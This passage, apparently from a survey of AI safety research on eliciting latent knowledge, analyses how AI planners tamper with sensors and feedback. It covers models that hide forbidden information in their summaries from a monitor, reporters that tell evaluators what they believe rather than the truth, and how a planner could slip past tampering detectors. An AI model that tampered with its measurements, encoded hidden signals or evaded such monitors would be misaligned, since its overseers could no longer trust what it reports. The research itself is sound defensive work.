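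The researchers saw a similar failure in an experiment with invented loan applications. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised each application, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary, but the researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summaries, but MONA didn't. The hidden signals came back when the researchers based MONA's approval on outcomes, by giving each summary to a separate, fixed model and checking its decision.

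Under MONA, the judge has to decide whether a step makes sense and can't approve it on the grounds that the predicted footage looks good, which gives up much of what made using that footage attractive.

### Decoupled approval

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), addresses one kind of tampering that short horizons allow, where an action corrupts the feedback on itself. Its method also trains an agent on approval of single steps, but at each step the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. The agent carries out one, asks for approval of the other, and learns only from that answer.

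Suppose that guarding the door deserves an approval of 1 and pressing a button deserves 0, but pressing the button adds 5 to the next feedback the agent receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it just took, it receives 1 for guarding and 5 for pressing, so it learns to press. Suppose instead that the agent picks one of the two actions at random and asks for feedback on an independently chosen action. Half of the feedback then includes the extra 5, whichever action the agent asked about.

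| Action | True approval | Feedback when asking about the action taken | Average feedback when asking independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the door | 1 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Press the button | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The corruption raises both averages equally, so the average for guarding is still 1 higher. Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action.

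The experiments used a three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The agent receives its feedback as the distance between two blocks, so it can change the feedback by moving them. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards and was not designed to penalize tampering. The table gives the results for agents trained with two standard algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning.

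| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
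| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by it. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from the short horizon alone. Agents trained on approval of the action they took tampered with the blocks when their route to the apples passed nearby, but didn't detour to reach them. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

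Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may improve only their own feedback. Judging predicted footage is one of those settings, because the false picture of the diamond appears only in the forecast for the plan that tampers. Asking about plans independently therefore doesn't spread the corruption evenly. Decoupling could help the vault only if the judge accurately rated each action on its merits, including actions that nobody carries out.

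### Scoring the diamond instead of the picture

Another approach changes how the owner scores plans, without limiting how far ahead the planner looks. The owner could score each plan by what the predictor infers about the vault instead of by the predicted footage. Tampering with the cameras would then not improve a plan's score.

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) responded to Ring and Orseau's delusion box by proposing an agent that first learns a model of its environment, then calculates its score from the state of that model. In Hibbard's main example, the environment has three switches. The agent normally sees two and scores by guessing the third. The delusion box lets it replace what it sees with anything it chooses. The switches follow a fixed pattern, except that one has a 1% chance of going the wrong way at each step. An agent that keeps watching can always guess correctly,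 but one step of false observations can lower its chance of being right to 99%, and a long spell lowers it further. Hibbard proves that the agent won't use the box.

The proof is too narrow for the vault problem. Hibbard's agent scores for knowing the state of switches it can't change, whereas the task in the vault is to keep a diamond safe. The agent also keeps watching only because the switches are unpredictable. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable environment, it would have no reason to keep looking once it had learned the pattern.

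Everitt and colleagues analysed the idea in a version of their grid world where the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. An agent that scores by what the camera shows can raise its score by covering the lens with these pictures, but one that scores by its belief about where the diamonds are gains nothing from them, provided the scoring function interprets the belief correctly.

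That condition is the difficult part. The predictor's internal state is a long list of numbers, and nothing in it is labelled "diamond". Hibbard's designer describes the target in words, as the switch that the agent can't see, and he assumes that some procedure will match the description to the learned model. He accepts that the description might match nothing. In the vault, it might match the wrong thing. Let $z$ be the predictor's internal state and $g(z)$ the part that the owner takes to represent the diamond's safety. The planner then picks

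$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}\,[g(z) \mid o, a],$$

and everything depends on $g$. The table applies three scores to the two plans from the earlier example.

| What the score measures | Guard the door | Loop old footage | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the footage shows a diamond | 0.90 | 0.99 | Loop |
| Whether the diamond is safe | 0.90 | 0.20 | Guard |
| Whether a viewer would think the diamond is safe | 0.90 | 0.99 | Loop |

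If the owner finds $g$ by training it on cases that people can label, the second and third scores, which correspond to the direct translator and the human simulator, fit the labels equally well. Scoring the world state therefore removes the incentive to tamper with the camera only if somebody has already solved ELK for at least this one question. Solving it for one question is easier than building a reporter that can answer anything, though it may be just as hard where the predictor has no single concept of a diamond.

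A good $g$ also has to stay accurate while the planner searches for plans that score well on it. A planner that can't gain from false footage may still gain from any unusual state that $g$ misclassifies as one where the diamond is safe. The probes in the earlier experiments did well, but their test was easier because no planner had selected the activations to fool them.

The meaning of the predictor's numbers can change too. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A scoring function built for the first model would reward the opposite of what the owner wants when applied to the second. A planner that takes future retraining into account could therefore gain by preventing it. Everitt and colleagues show that this incentive disappears if the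 planner assumes its present predictor will choose all its future actions, although the owner still has to find the diamond in the predictor's numbers again after every update.

Finally, this method works only if the predictor represents the diamond, so it would also fail against a fake that no future observation could expose. Checking the pedestal in person would expose an ordinary screen or a loop of old footage, so the owner could make the predictor more likely to represent the diamond in those cases by training it on occasions when somebody later does this check.

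## Whether correct feedback can guarantee honest answers

Checking the pedestal after every training case also gives the owner labels with no mistakes. But the counterexamples of Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter rewarded only for correct answers may not have learned to tell the truth, even if it is capable enough to earn that reward every time. Each counterexample assumes a particular kind of predictor. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues tried to prove in general what correct feedback can and can't guarantee.

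### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which the path test for incentives also uses. These are Bayes nets with three kinds of node. Chance nodes represent facts about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. A decision node represents the agent's choice, which here is its answer to a question. Its probabilities are not fixed, because the agent's policy supplies them. A utility node represents the reward.

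A variable is observable if the developers can see its value and latent if they can't. The training reward can depend only on observable variables, but the owner wants honest answers about latent ones.

The proofs need two diagrams, one for how the world really works and one for what the agent believes about it. An answer is truthful if it matches the real value of the variable. It is honest if it is the agent's own best guess, which for a variable $Y$ and information $i$ is

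$$\arg\max_y \; P_{\text{agent}}(Y = y \mid i).$$

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but untruthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they took bribes, so he disallows a good goal. He is honest too, but his mistake comes from a bad model of the world, not bad information.

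Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess, however confident the agent is. In the earlier example of repeated memory accesses, the predictor assigned a 49% probability to tampering, so the honest answer to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" would be no. The vault's owner would surely want to know that the probability was 49%. Friedl and colleagues chose the definition partly because today's language models usually make claims without giving probabilities.

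Asking for a confidence score may not be a good substitute. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and the maths solutions extreme ones, so the maths would account for nearly all the spread in scores. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions well, but the maths accounted for less than 60% of the spread for every method. Equal confidence about both would give 50%.

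### What correct feedback does achieve

The paper also contains a positive result, although its title is about impossibility. In suitable environments, if a sufficiently capable agent has enough information to settle the question, it is honest exactly when it is truthful.

The proof relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, who are also co-authors of this paper. Suppose an agent performs almost perfectly across many altered versions of its environment, never falling more than $\delta$ short of the best possible expected reward. For small $\delta$, its beliefs must then be close to the true probabilities, with an error of at most $C\delta$ for some constant $C$. If the information settles the question, the true answer has a real probability of 1, so

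$$P_{\text{agent}}(\text{true answer} \mid i) \;\geq\; 1 - C\delta.$$

If $C$ were 10, this probability would be above one half for any $\delta$ below 0.05. The true answer would then be the agent's best guess, so giving its best guess would mean telling the truth.

"Suitable" means that the best answer depends on the state of the world and that the answer affects only the reward. A reporter answering questions about recorded robberies fits this description, but a reporter whose answers decide which plan the vault carries out fits it less well.

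The requirement about information is also demanding, since a predictor often can't be certain how a robbery will end. But if an evaluator who is always right rewards true answers, an unsure agent still has a reason to report its best guess honestly. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that the diamond is gone, answering "gone" earns 0.7 on average, while answering "safe" earns 0.3.

Economists have long known how to design auctions and scoring rules that make it worthwhile for people to reveal what they know, but these methods provide a reward with each use. The vault's reporter has to stay honest after training, in cases where nobody can check the answer and reward it, so whether it does depends on how it generalises from its training.

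### An evaluator with predictable mistakes

Friedl and colleagues next add an evaluator, a person or mechanism that forms its own best guess and gives the agent a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches that guess, or 0 if not. An agent is robustly capable on the training cases if it earns the highest possible expected reward in every kind of case among them. An evaluation simulator is an agent that answers with whatever the evaluator believes, and it is called the human simulator when the evaluator is a person.

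If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is provably an evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. In that case, matching the verdict earns more reward, so an agent that always earns the most reward must give an answer it doesn't believe.

Many ordinary errors don't count as learnable. Suppose the predictor can tell that the diamond is gone and that a screen hides the theft. If such screens fool the evaluator 40% of the time, "gone" still scores 0.6 on average and "safe" scores 0.4, so the honest answer is best. If they fool the evaluator 60% of the time, the scores swap and "safe" becomes the best answer. A kind of mistake therefore does harm if the agent can recognise the cases in which the evaluator will probably make it, even if the mistake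 is rare. Frequent mistakes can be harmless if the agent can't predict them.

The theorem's conclusion is probably less drastic in practice than it sounds, because robust capability is a very strict standard. In the earlier example, where 5 of 10,000 labels were wrong, an honest reporter would match 99.95% of the labels and still not count as robustly capable. Real training rarely reaches a perfect score, so it might still produce an honest reporter despite a few wrong labels, even though the reward always favors matching them.

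### An evaluator who is right throughout training

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in at least one kind of case outside it. Under this assumption, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

For example, suppose the vault's owner trains a reporter on 1,000 cases in which any tampering is obvious, and a robber later puts up a perfect screen. The table shows whether each reporter's answer is true and whether it matches the evaluator's verdict.

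| Cases (invented figures) | Honest reporter's answer | Evaluation simulator's answer | Points for truth (honest, simulator) | Points for matching the evaluator (honest, simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 in which the vault stops the robber | Safe | Safe | 600, 600 | 600, 600 |
| 300 in which the robber walks out with the diamond in view | Gone | Gone | 300, 300 | 300, 300 |
| 100 in which a crooked photograph covers the lens and the diamond is gone | Gone | Gone | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
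| 1 later case with a perfect screen, and the diamond gone | Gone | Safe | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Both reporters score 1,000 out of 1,000 in training, whichever way the owner counts, and they would still be tied after a million more cases of the same kinds.

The proof follows the same pattern, with two possible goals, saying what is true and saying what the evaluator believes. In training, the best policies for the two goals are identical. An agent that pursues the second goal with perfect skill everywhere is therefore robustly capable on the training cases, and a method that accepts any such agent may accept this one. On the screened case, it skilfully gives the wrong answer. Friedl and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them for a goal the developers didn't intend.

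The owner could make things worse by continuing to train the reporter after the vault goes into service. If the screened case is added to the training data with the evaluator's label, "safe", and the predictor can recognise the screen, the reporter can learn the evaluator's mistake. Training might have produced the simulator anyway, but now the simulator gets more reward than the honest reporter.

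### What the proof takes for granted

The theorem is not very surprising given its definition of indifference. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either one. The theorem is then that developers who can't rule out the simulator may get it. The useful part is the demonstration that perfect grades don't rule out the simulator. By the same reasoning, the method may also produce the honest reporter, and the theorem gives no probability for either outcome.

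Friedl and colleagues summarise the result as a limit on any feedback-based method that depends only on behaviour, which is broader than what the theorem covers. Standard training also depends only on behaviour, but its inductive bias might reliably lead to one kind of agent among those with perfect scores. If somebody showed that it leads to honest ones, the method would not count as indifferent and the theorem wouldn't apply.

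The proofs also assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. This sets aside ARC's worry about predictors with no concept of a diamond. The assumption barely weakens the negative result, since a guarantee that fails when everyone shares concepts is unlikely to hold when they don't. The positive result depends on it much more. If the predictor has no variable that corresponds to the diamond, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer about the diamond.

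The theorem does undermine the hope that more labels or more careful evaluators will be enough by themselves. Better evaluators still help, because they leave fewer cases in which an evaluation simulator answers wrongly, but the planner may be searching for those cases.

The theorem doesn't rule out penalties on how a reporter computes its answers, since these are meant to favour some capable reporters over others. It also doesn't rule out anomaly detection, which examines why the predictor makes a forecast and doesn't need a reporter. Friedl and colleagues themselves suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. But a method outside the theorem's scope can still run into the same ambiguity. For example, a probe trained on labelled cases reads activations instead of behaviour, but it may learn to detect something else that happened to match the labels.

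### How often training might choose the simulator

The theorem gives no odds, so the disagreement is about which solution training tends to find when several fit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* presents the hopeful view. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and for a model that already has a clear concept of truth, reporting the truth may be simpler than reproducing an evaluator's peculiar errors. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, a strong model recovered more of the truth from a weak model's labels if it had first trained on unlabelled material related to the task. One would expect this result if making the right concept more prominent helps training find it.

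But some wrong rules are simple too. Agreeing with the user is one, and it can earn a lot of reward. In the vault, "safe if the picture shows a diamond" is about as simple as a rule can be. The 100 crooked photographs in the training data contradict it, but they fit "safe if the picture shows a diamond and nothing looks odd", which is only slightly longer and gives the wrong answer for the perfect screen.

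Experiments by Canavan and colleagues suggest that the result depends on how strongly the rival feature stands out in the model. Rewriting a maths solution in the past or future tense changed the accuracy of most methods by less than two percentage points, far less than the note about a character agreeing with the solution did. The researchers also asked which comments from a news site were sexually explicit. All but one of the methods gave answers that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

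Many of those methods used no labels, so they don't test the theorem's exact setting. The closest match is the probe trained on correct labels for easy statements about numbers, which also failed on the comments. This is one kind of probe on language models, and nobody knows how prominent "what a viewer would think" is inside a video predictor. A language model learns from text full of human opinions. A model that predicts camera footage of a vault is less likely to represent a viewer's beliefs, but it very likely represents how the picture looks. For many kinds of tampering, that would be enough to produce the same wrong answers.

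### Doing without an evaluator

No one seems to have published a direct reply to the theorem yet. The closest is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month later and doesn't cite the theorem, although Ward worked on both papers. It proposes not rewarding answers for pleasing anyone. Its predictor estimates how likely statements are, given a fixed set of data. Training moves these estimates towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and some starting assumptions. Training never takes into account what happens when people act on the estimates.

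Before training, software would rewrite the data to separate facts from reports. If a guard writes that the diamond is safe, the data would record that the guard wrote this. The system would have to consider "the diamond is safe" as a separate statement and a possible explanation for what the guard wrote. The owner could then ask whether the diamond is safe instead of what a guard would say, two questions that a human simulator answers the same way.

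Different wording wouldn't achieve much alone, but the design also makes the system use its explanations in its forecasts. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a guard walks into the room and doesn't appear in the footage. An explanation without a screen gives the missing guard a probability of 0.01, while one with a screen gives 0.99. Under a standard logarithmic loss, the loss is about 4.6 for the first explanation and 0.01 for the second. A system that has to forecast the footage from its stated explanation would incur a much higher loss if it denied the screen, even though no evaluator had labelled the case.

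This is a promising way to break the tie, but it has gaps. Denying that there is a screen carries no penalty if the screen leaves no trace in any of the data. Nobody has built the rewriting software, and the paper gives only the requirements it must meet. Bengio and colleagues also assume that training will settle on factual explanations because one fact can explain reports from many sources, which they say experiments need to check. They accept that their design only partly solves ELK, since the network may hold beliefs it can't express in words.

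Their main theorem addresses the worry that training might happen to produce a dangerous predictor anyway. It states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\leq\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same loss, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones. In their illustration, a harmful chatbot has to get past the predictor 100 times with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these 10,000 mistakes, and the mistakes are unrelated, the share that make all of them is

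$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}.$$

They point out that the theorem doesn't need the mistakes to be unrelated. The illustration does, however, and an evaluation simulator's mistakes all have the same cause. A predictor that has learned the wrong meaning of "safe" will be wrong about every hidden screen, much as one shared weakness can defeat a whole set of cameras. The illustration also doesn't describe harm from a single wrong answer, which can be enough to lose the diamond from the vault. Against an evaluation simulator, the proposal therefore depends less on dangerous predictors being rare than on training that penalizes denying the screen, as in the example of the missing guard.

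## Whether covert tampering leaves traces a detector can learn

If a guard walks into the room and never appears on camera, the missing image reveals the screen. People can recognise botched tampering like this even if they would miss the same trick done well. In 2023, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, which tested whether a detector that learns from botched attempts can also catch successful ones. Its experiments were the first to build on ARC's idea of using the relationship between several sensors to find out what a model knows.

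### What a failed attempt leaves behind

Honest plans and tampering plans tend to fail in different ways. If an honest plan fails because the vault's locks jam, the thief leaves with the diamond and every working sensor shows that it is gone. If a thief tries to fake the footage from two cameras and manages only one, the two feeds contradict each other, and anyone can notice this without knowing how the tampering worked.

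Suppose a plan removes the diamond and tries to fake three sensors, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success.

| Chance of faking each sensor | All three look good | Readings disagree | All three look bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72.9% | 27.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% | 3.0% | Almost never |
| 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.3% | Almost never |

A clumsy tamperer leaves contradictory readings in more than a quarter of attempts, but a very skilful one does so in only about 3 out of 1,000. A planner makes these contradictions rarer still, because it avoids plans whose predicted readings contradict each other. Redwood's researchers suggest producing examples on purpose. People could stage partial tampering, or developers could train a copy of the AI with a weaker penalty for contradictory readings, in a setting where tampering would do little harm.

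This won't help if tampering never fails partway. If all three sensors share a weakness, a plan might fake either all of them or none. Christiano's example of an AI that commits to a hash of its future actions was meant to show that tampering can be all or nothing.

Redwood's researchers also consider why sensor readings agree, which ARC hoped to check with a camera and a pressure plate. The predictor may compute whether the diamond is there and use the answer to forecast every sensor's reading. If so, a method might find that shared step in trusted cases and check whether a new forecast relies on it.

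Both arguments depend on how the predictor works. A detector can learn about successful tampering from failed attempts only if the predictor processes the two in a similar way, and the researchers weren't sure that this idea was coherent. They also saw a problem with tampering by outsiders. If a thief attacks the cameras and the vault's AI fights him off, the diamond is safe. But the predictor may register that the readings could easily have been contradictory, and the detector might then reject a good defence.

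### A vault made of code

The benchmark's diamond dataset consists of the short Python programs described earlier. In these programs, the vault is a list of items, and measurements of shine, hardness and printed description replace the camera. A case is a real positive if all three measurements look good and the diamond is there, and a fake positive if they look good but the diamond is gone. Here is a simplified example of each.

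| | Real positive | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|
| Protector | Adds shiny glass to the end of the list | Puts a hard rock at the front and rewrites the code that reports the shine and the description |
| Robber | Removes the last item, which is the glass | Removes the last item, which is the diamond |
| Left in the vault | The diamond | The rock |
| Greatest shine | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the rewritten code |
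| Greatest hardness | 5, from the diamond | 5, from the rock |
| Description contains "Diamond" | Yes, because the vault lists its contents | Yes, because the rewritten code always prints it |

The robber runs the same line of code in both programs, so a detector has to work out what that line does to the list.

The researchers wrote 105 action templates that can be filled in to produce thousands of actions. With the 29 easy templates, the readings never all look good when the diamond is gone. The other 76 make tampering possible. Each program combines one to four actions by the protector with three to five by the robber. Trusted cases use only easy actions, so their readings are always right. Untrusted cases use both kinds, and the detector's training data has no labels showing which of these cases still contain a diamond.

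There are 5,000 trusted training cases, half of them with the diamond still in the vault, and 20,000 untrusted ones:

| Untrusted training cases | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 40% | 8,000 |
| Fake positives | 10% | 2,000 |
| All three readings look bad | 35% | 7,000 |
| Readings disagree | 15% | 3,000 |

A fifth of the untrusted cases that look good on every reading are fake. The researchers made eight versions of the dataset, each leaving out a random quarter of the hard actions.

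The test set leaves out cases where the diamond is safe but at least one sensor reading would have looked good even if the diamond were gone. Such cases made up half of the programs the researchers generated. A detector of diamonds should accept them, while a detector of tampering might reject them. The researchers thought either kind of detector could remove the incentive to tamper, so leaving these cases out is reasonable, but the test doesn't show what a detector would do with a safe diamond and a compromised sensor.

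To compare detectors, let $q(x)$ be the score a detector gives to case $x$, with higher scores for cases where the diamond seems to be really there. The real-versus-fake AUROC is

$$P\big(q(x_{\text{real}}) > q(x_{\text{fake}})\big),$$

the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake one. A score below 0.5, which is worse than guessing, means that the detector usually ranks the fake higher. Cases with a bad reading don't count, since the judge would reject those plans anyway.

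### Stories, edited texts and programs

The other three datasets have the same structure but different subjects.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Fake positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated stories | A story in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The AI fools the auditor on all three without earning the money |
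| Text properties | A text, with changes to make if it meets certain conditions | Whether the edited text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film | The text doesn't meet the last condition, but other changes add all three features |
| Function correctness | A programming problem, some tests and a program | Whether the program passes each test | The program passes every test but is wrong |

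In one fake positive from the last dataset, a program that should add two numbers doubles the first one instead. Its tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so it passes both.

The stories are closest to judging a plan before anyone carries it out. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote them and supplied the auditor's findings and the answer to whether the money was really in the account. In some stories the AI earns its money by hacking or forgery, so a detector can't succeed just by looking for words that suggest crime. In others, outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure.

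### Training a detector without labelled tampering

The researchers compared their methods with simple baselines. One trains a language model on the trusted cases to classify whether all the readings look good, which works if the model happens to learn to check for the diamond. Another trains the model to predict the readings in every case, then uses the probability it assigns to all of them looking good. This works if that probability is lower when the good readings depend on tampering.

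The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, uses the activations of the model that predicts readings. The researchers train a probe on these activations to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones whose readings disagree. In the diamond dataset, these are 5,000 cases with no tampering and 3,000 in which something like tampering has almost certainly happened. The researchers leave all untrusted cases whose readings agree out of training, then use the probe to score those where all the readings look good.

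Two other probes use different clues. The "dirtiness" probe learns to tell trusted cases with good readings from untrusted cases with good readings. The untrusted group includes both real and fake positives, but the probe may score the fakes as more likely to be untrusted. Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction in the activations that separates good readings from bad ones. The probe then trains on trusted cases and has to rely on something other than the readings.

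Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the model itself. The model forecasts each reading and also makes an overall forecast of whether all of them will look good. It goes on learning about individual readings from every case, but it learns the overall forecast only from trusted cases and from untrusted cases with at least one bad reading. Successful tampering therefore no longer teaches it to make a good overall forecast. The researchers hoped that this forecast would come to depend on whether the diamond was there, since that is what produces good readings in trusted cases. (One sentence in the paper describes the exclusion the other way round, but the formula and the appendix support this version, which is also the one that fits the reasoning.)

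Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamonds. The explanation for its success is doubtful, because the score was 0.90 when the researchers dropped the training on individual readings and kept only the restricted overall forecast.

### Where the detectors worked

For comparison, the researchers trained another probe on the correct labels for untrusted cases, which a real owner wouldn't have.

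| Dataset | Best method without those labels | Compared with the baselines | Compared with the probe trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Probing for evidence of tampering | Much better | The paper gives conflicting accounts |
| Generated stories | Probing for evidence of tampering | Better | Clearly worse |
| Text properties | Probing for evidence of tampering | Better | Clearly worse |
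| Function correctness | The baselines | No method did better | Much worse |

On the diamonds, the probe for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* reports in its discussion of results that no method came close to the probe trained on correct labels, but a summary elsewhere in the paper reports that four did. A perfect score is 1, so the best probe was at most 0.07 behind the one trained on correct labels. That is a small gap for a method with no labelled tampering, though it still ranked the fake diamond above the real one in about 7% of pairs.

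On the stories, some of the simplest methods did worse than guessing because a feature that was correlated with success in the trusted stories was correlated with fakes in the untrusted ones.

The two datasets with the weakest results differ from the others in two ways. The models predicted their measurements less well, with AUROC scores between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with more than 0.9 on the diamonds and stories. Contradictory readings are also poor evidence of tampering in these two datasets, because a program with an ordinary bug will often pass some tests and fail others. The results fit the idea that detectors need failed tampering to learn from, but they don't establish it, because the poorer predictions could also explain the weak results.

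The researchers also tried replacing Python's keywords and symbols in the diamond programs with random letters. This barely affected the scores, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the generated data and very little on prior knowledge of Python. More encouragingly, the detectors did about as well on actions not in their training data.

A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. Probing for evidence of tampering then broke down. The researchers think the probe may learn to detect whether the overseer will find evidence of tampering, instead of whether there is any tampering. The two answers are the same when tampering fails and opposite when it succeeds. This is the same mistake the human simulator makes. A capable predictor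 could well represent what the overseer will notice just as prominently without the added passage, since this often affects what happens next. Training the whole model to recognise evidence of tampering, instead of a probe, worked much better, and some versions scored between 0.9 and 0.95.

### When a planner is looking for gaps

A detector's owner has to choose a threshold score below which to reject a plan. The researchers chose the threshold without correct labels by treating the scores as a mixture of two bell curves, the lower one for fakes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through, and the probe for evidence of tampering let through 3.8%.

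No planner was searching for programs that would fool the detector, however. Suppose that a planner's 50 best-rated plans all involve tampering and that each has an independent 3.8% chance of passing. The probability that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.962^{50} \approx 0.86.$$

The researchers say that future work should test detectors against systems with an incentive to evade them. Research on other probes suggests that detectors could perform much worse against such systems. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) cites experiments that adjusted a model's activations directly until probes caught none of its harmful behaviour, although the behaviour continued. A planner has less control over the predictor's activations because it can only influence them through its choice of actions, but it can try a great many.

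### Two classifiers that learn to disagree

Probing for evidence of tampering requires examples in which tampering only partly succeeds and leaves contradictory readings. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that doesn't need such examples. In every trusted case, "the diamond is safe" and "the readings look good" are either both true or both false, so a single classifier might learn either one. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) therefore trains two classifiers and encourages them to learn different things.

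Both classifiers have to match the trusted labels. Let $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ be the probabilities they give to a good outcome in an untrusted case $x$. ACE calculates

$$d(x) = \big(1 - p_1(x)\big)\,p_2(x),$$

which is high when the first classifier expects a bad outcome and the second a good one. It picks the cases with the highest values and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently, using the loss

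$$-\log\big(1 - p_1(x)\big) - \log p_2(x).$$

Suppose one case has $p_1 = 0.6$ and $p_2 = 0.9$, so $d = 0.36$. In another, both classifiers give a high probability that all is well, with $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.97$, so $d$ is about 0.05. ACE would pick the first case, push $p_1$ towards 0 and $p_2$ towards 1, and leave the second case alone. In general, ACE allows disagreement in either direction. For tampering, Daniels and colleagues use only the direction with low $p_1$ and high $p_2$, because in this benchmark readings can look good without a diamond but hardly ever look bad with one. The first classifier should therefore become the diamond detector.

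Probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of that score on the diamonds. It was further behind on the stories, but still did much better than the baselines. ACE treats the untrusted cases as unlabelled and ignores their readings, so these results are good evidence that a detector can sometimes do without failed attempts.

Daniels and colleagues report that Redwood's own scores for its probe were 0.95 and 0.86, well below what they got with the same method. They suspect the gap comes from small differences in the models that predict the measurements, and they warn against comparing figures between the two papers. If they are right, retraining the predictor can change a score by as much as 0.1, so any single score for these detectors is only a rough guide.

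ACE also requires a rough estimate of how common tampering is. Daniels and colleagues required the classifiers to disagree on at least 10% of untrusted cases, and about 10% of the cases were fake positives. If only 1% had been, the classifiers would still have had to disagree on at least 2,000 of 20,000 cases, and at least 1,800 of those would have involved no successful tampering. The diamond detector would then have been trained to reject honest plans. In tests on other tasks, a version that assumed too much disagreement performed poorly. The researchers propose estimating the right figure by raising it until the loss gets noticeably worse, but they call their cutoff somewhat ad hoc.

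The classifiers may also match every trusted label but disagree on untrusted cases because of a feature unrelated to tampering, such as how complicated a program is. This is a real risk for the vault, because untrusted cases are harder than trusted ones whether or not they involve tampering. Using the readings as well would presumably help, and a cautious owner could run both detectors and reject any plan that either one flagged.

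### Asking a larger model

Redwood used small models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and didn't simply ask a chatbot whether the diamond was safe. The researchers accepted that asking would solve at least some of the datasets, since GPT-4's answers were the correct labels for the stories, but they wanted to prepare for models that can infer more from a plan than people can. Asked about the diamond, such a model might act as a human simulator, giving the answer a person would give, because no human-written text pairs that question with an answer that required superhuman understanding.

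Prompting a model to detect lies often works well on the kinds of lies that researchers study today. In a 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, larger models given only a prompt, with no examples, often outperformed detectors fine-tuned for the task. Prompting is therefore useful to anyone who needs a monitor now, and it raises the standard that trained detectors have to beat. The result doesn't count against Redwood's reasoning, which concerned cases that people can't understand.

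Other researchers are still looking for ways to read knowledge from a model without correct labels. One earlier approach searched a model's activations for a feature that is consistent in the way truth is, but later work questioned whether it found knowledge or just the most prominent feature. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* instead compares how a model processes the correct option and the wrong ones, an idea taken from a lie-detector procedure called the Concealed Information Test. To use this method in the vault, someone would have to include the true account among the options, which is difficult if the tampering relies on a trick nobody has thought of.

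### Average cases and worst cases

In an accompanying post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's researchers say they think detecting tampering would solve "average-case narrow ELK" in nearly all cases, particularly where people could measure the outcome reliably if nobody tampered. ARC wants a method that works in every case anyone can describe. Probing for evidence of tampering fails that standard, because one can imagine a predictor that represents successful and failed tampering in completely unrelated ways. Redwood's researchers would want to know whether real predictors do this.

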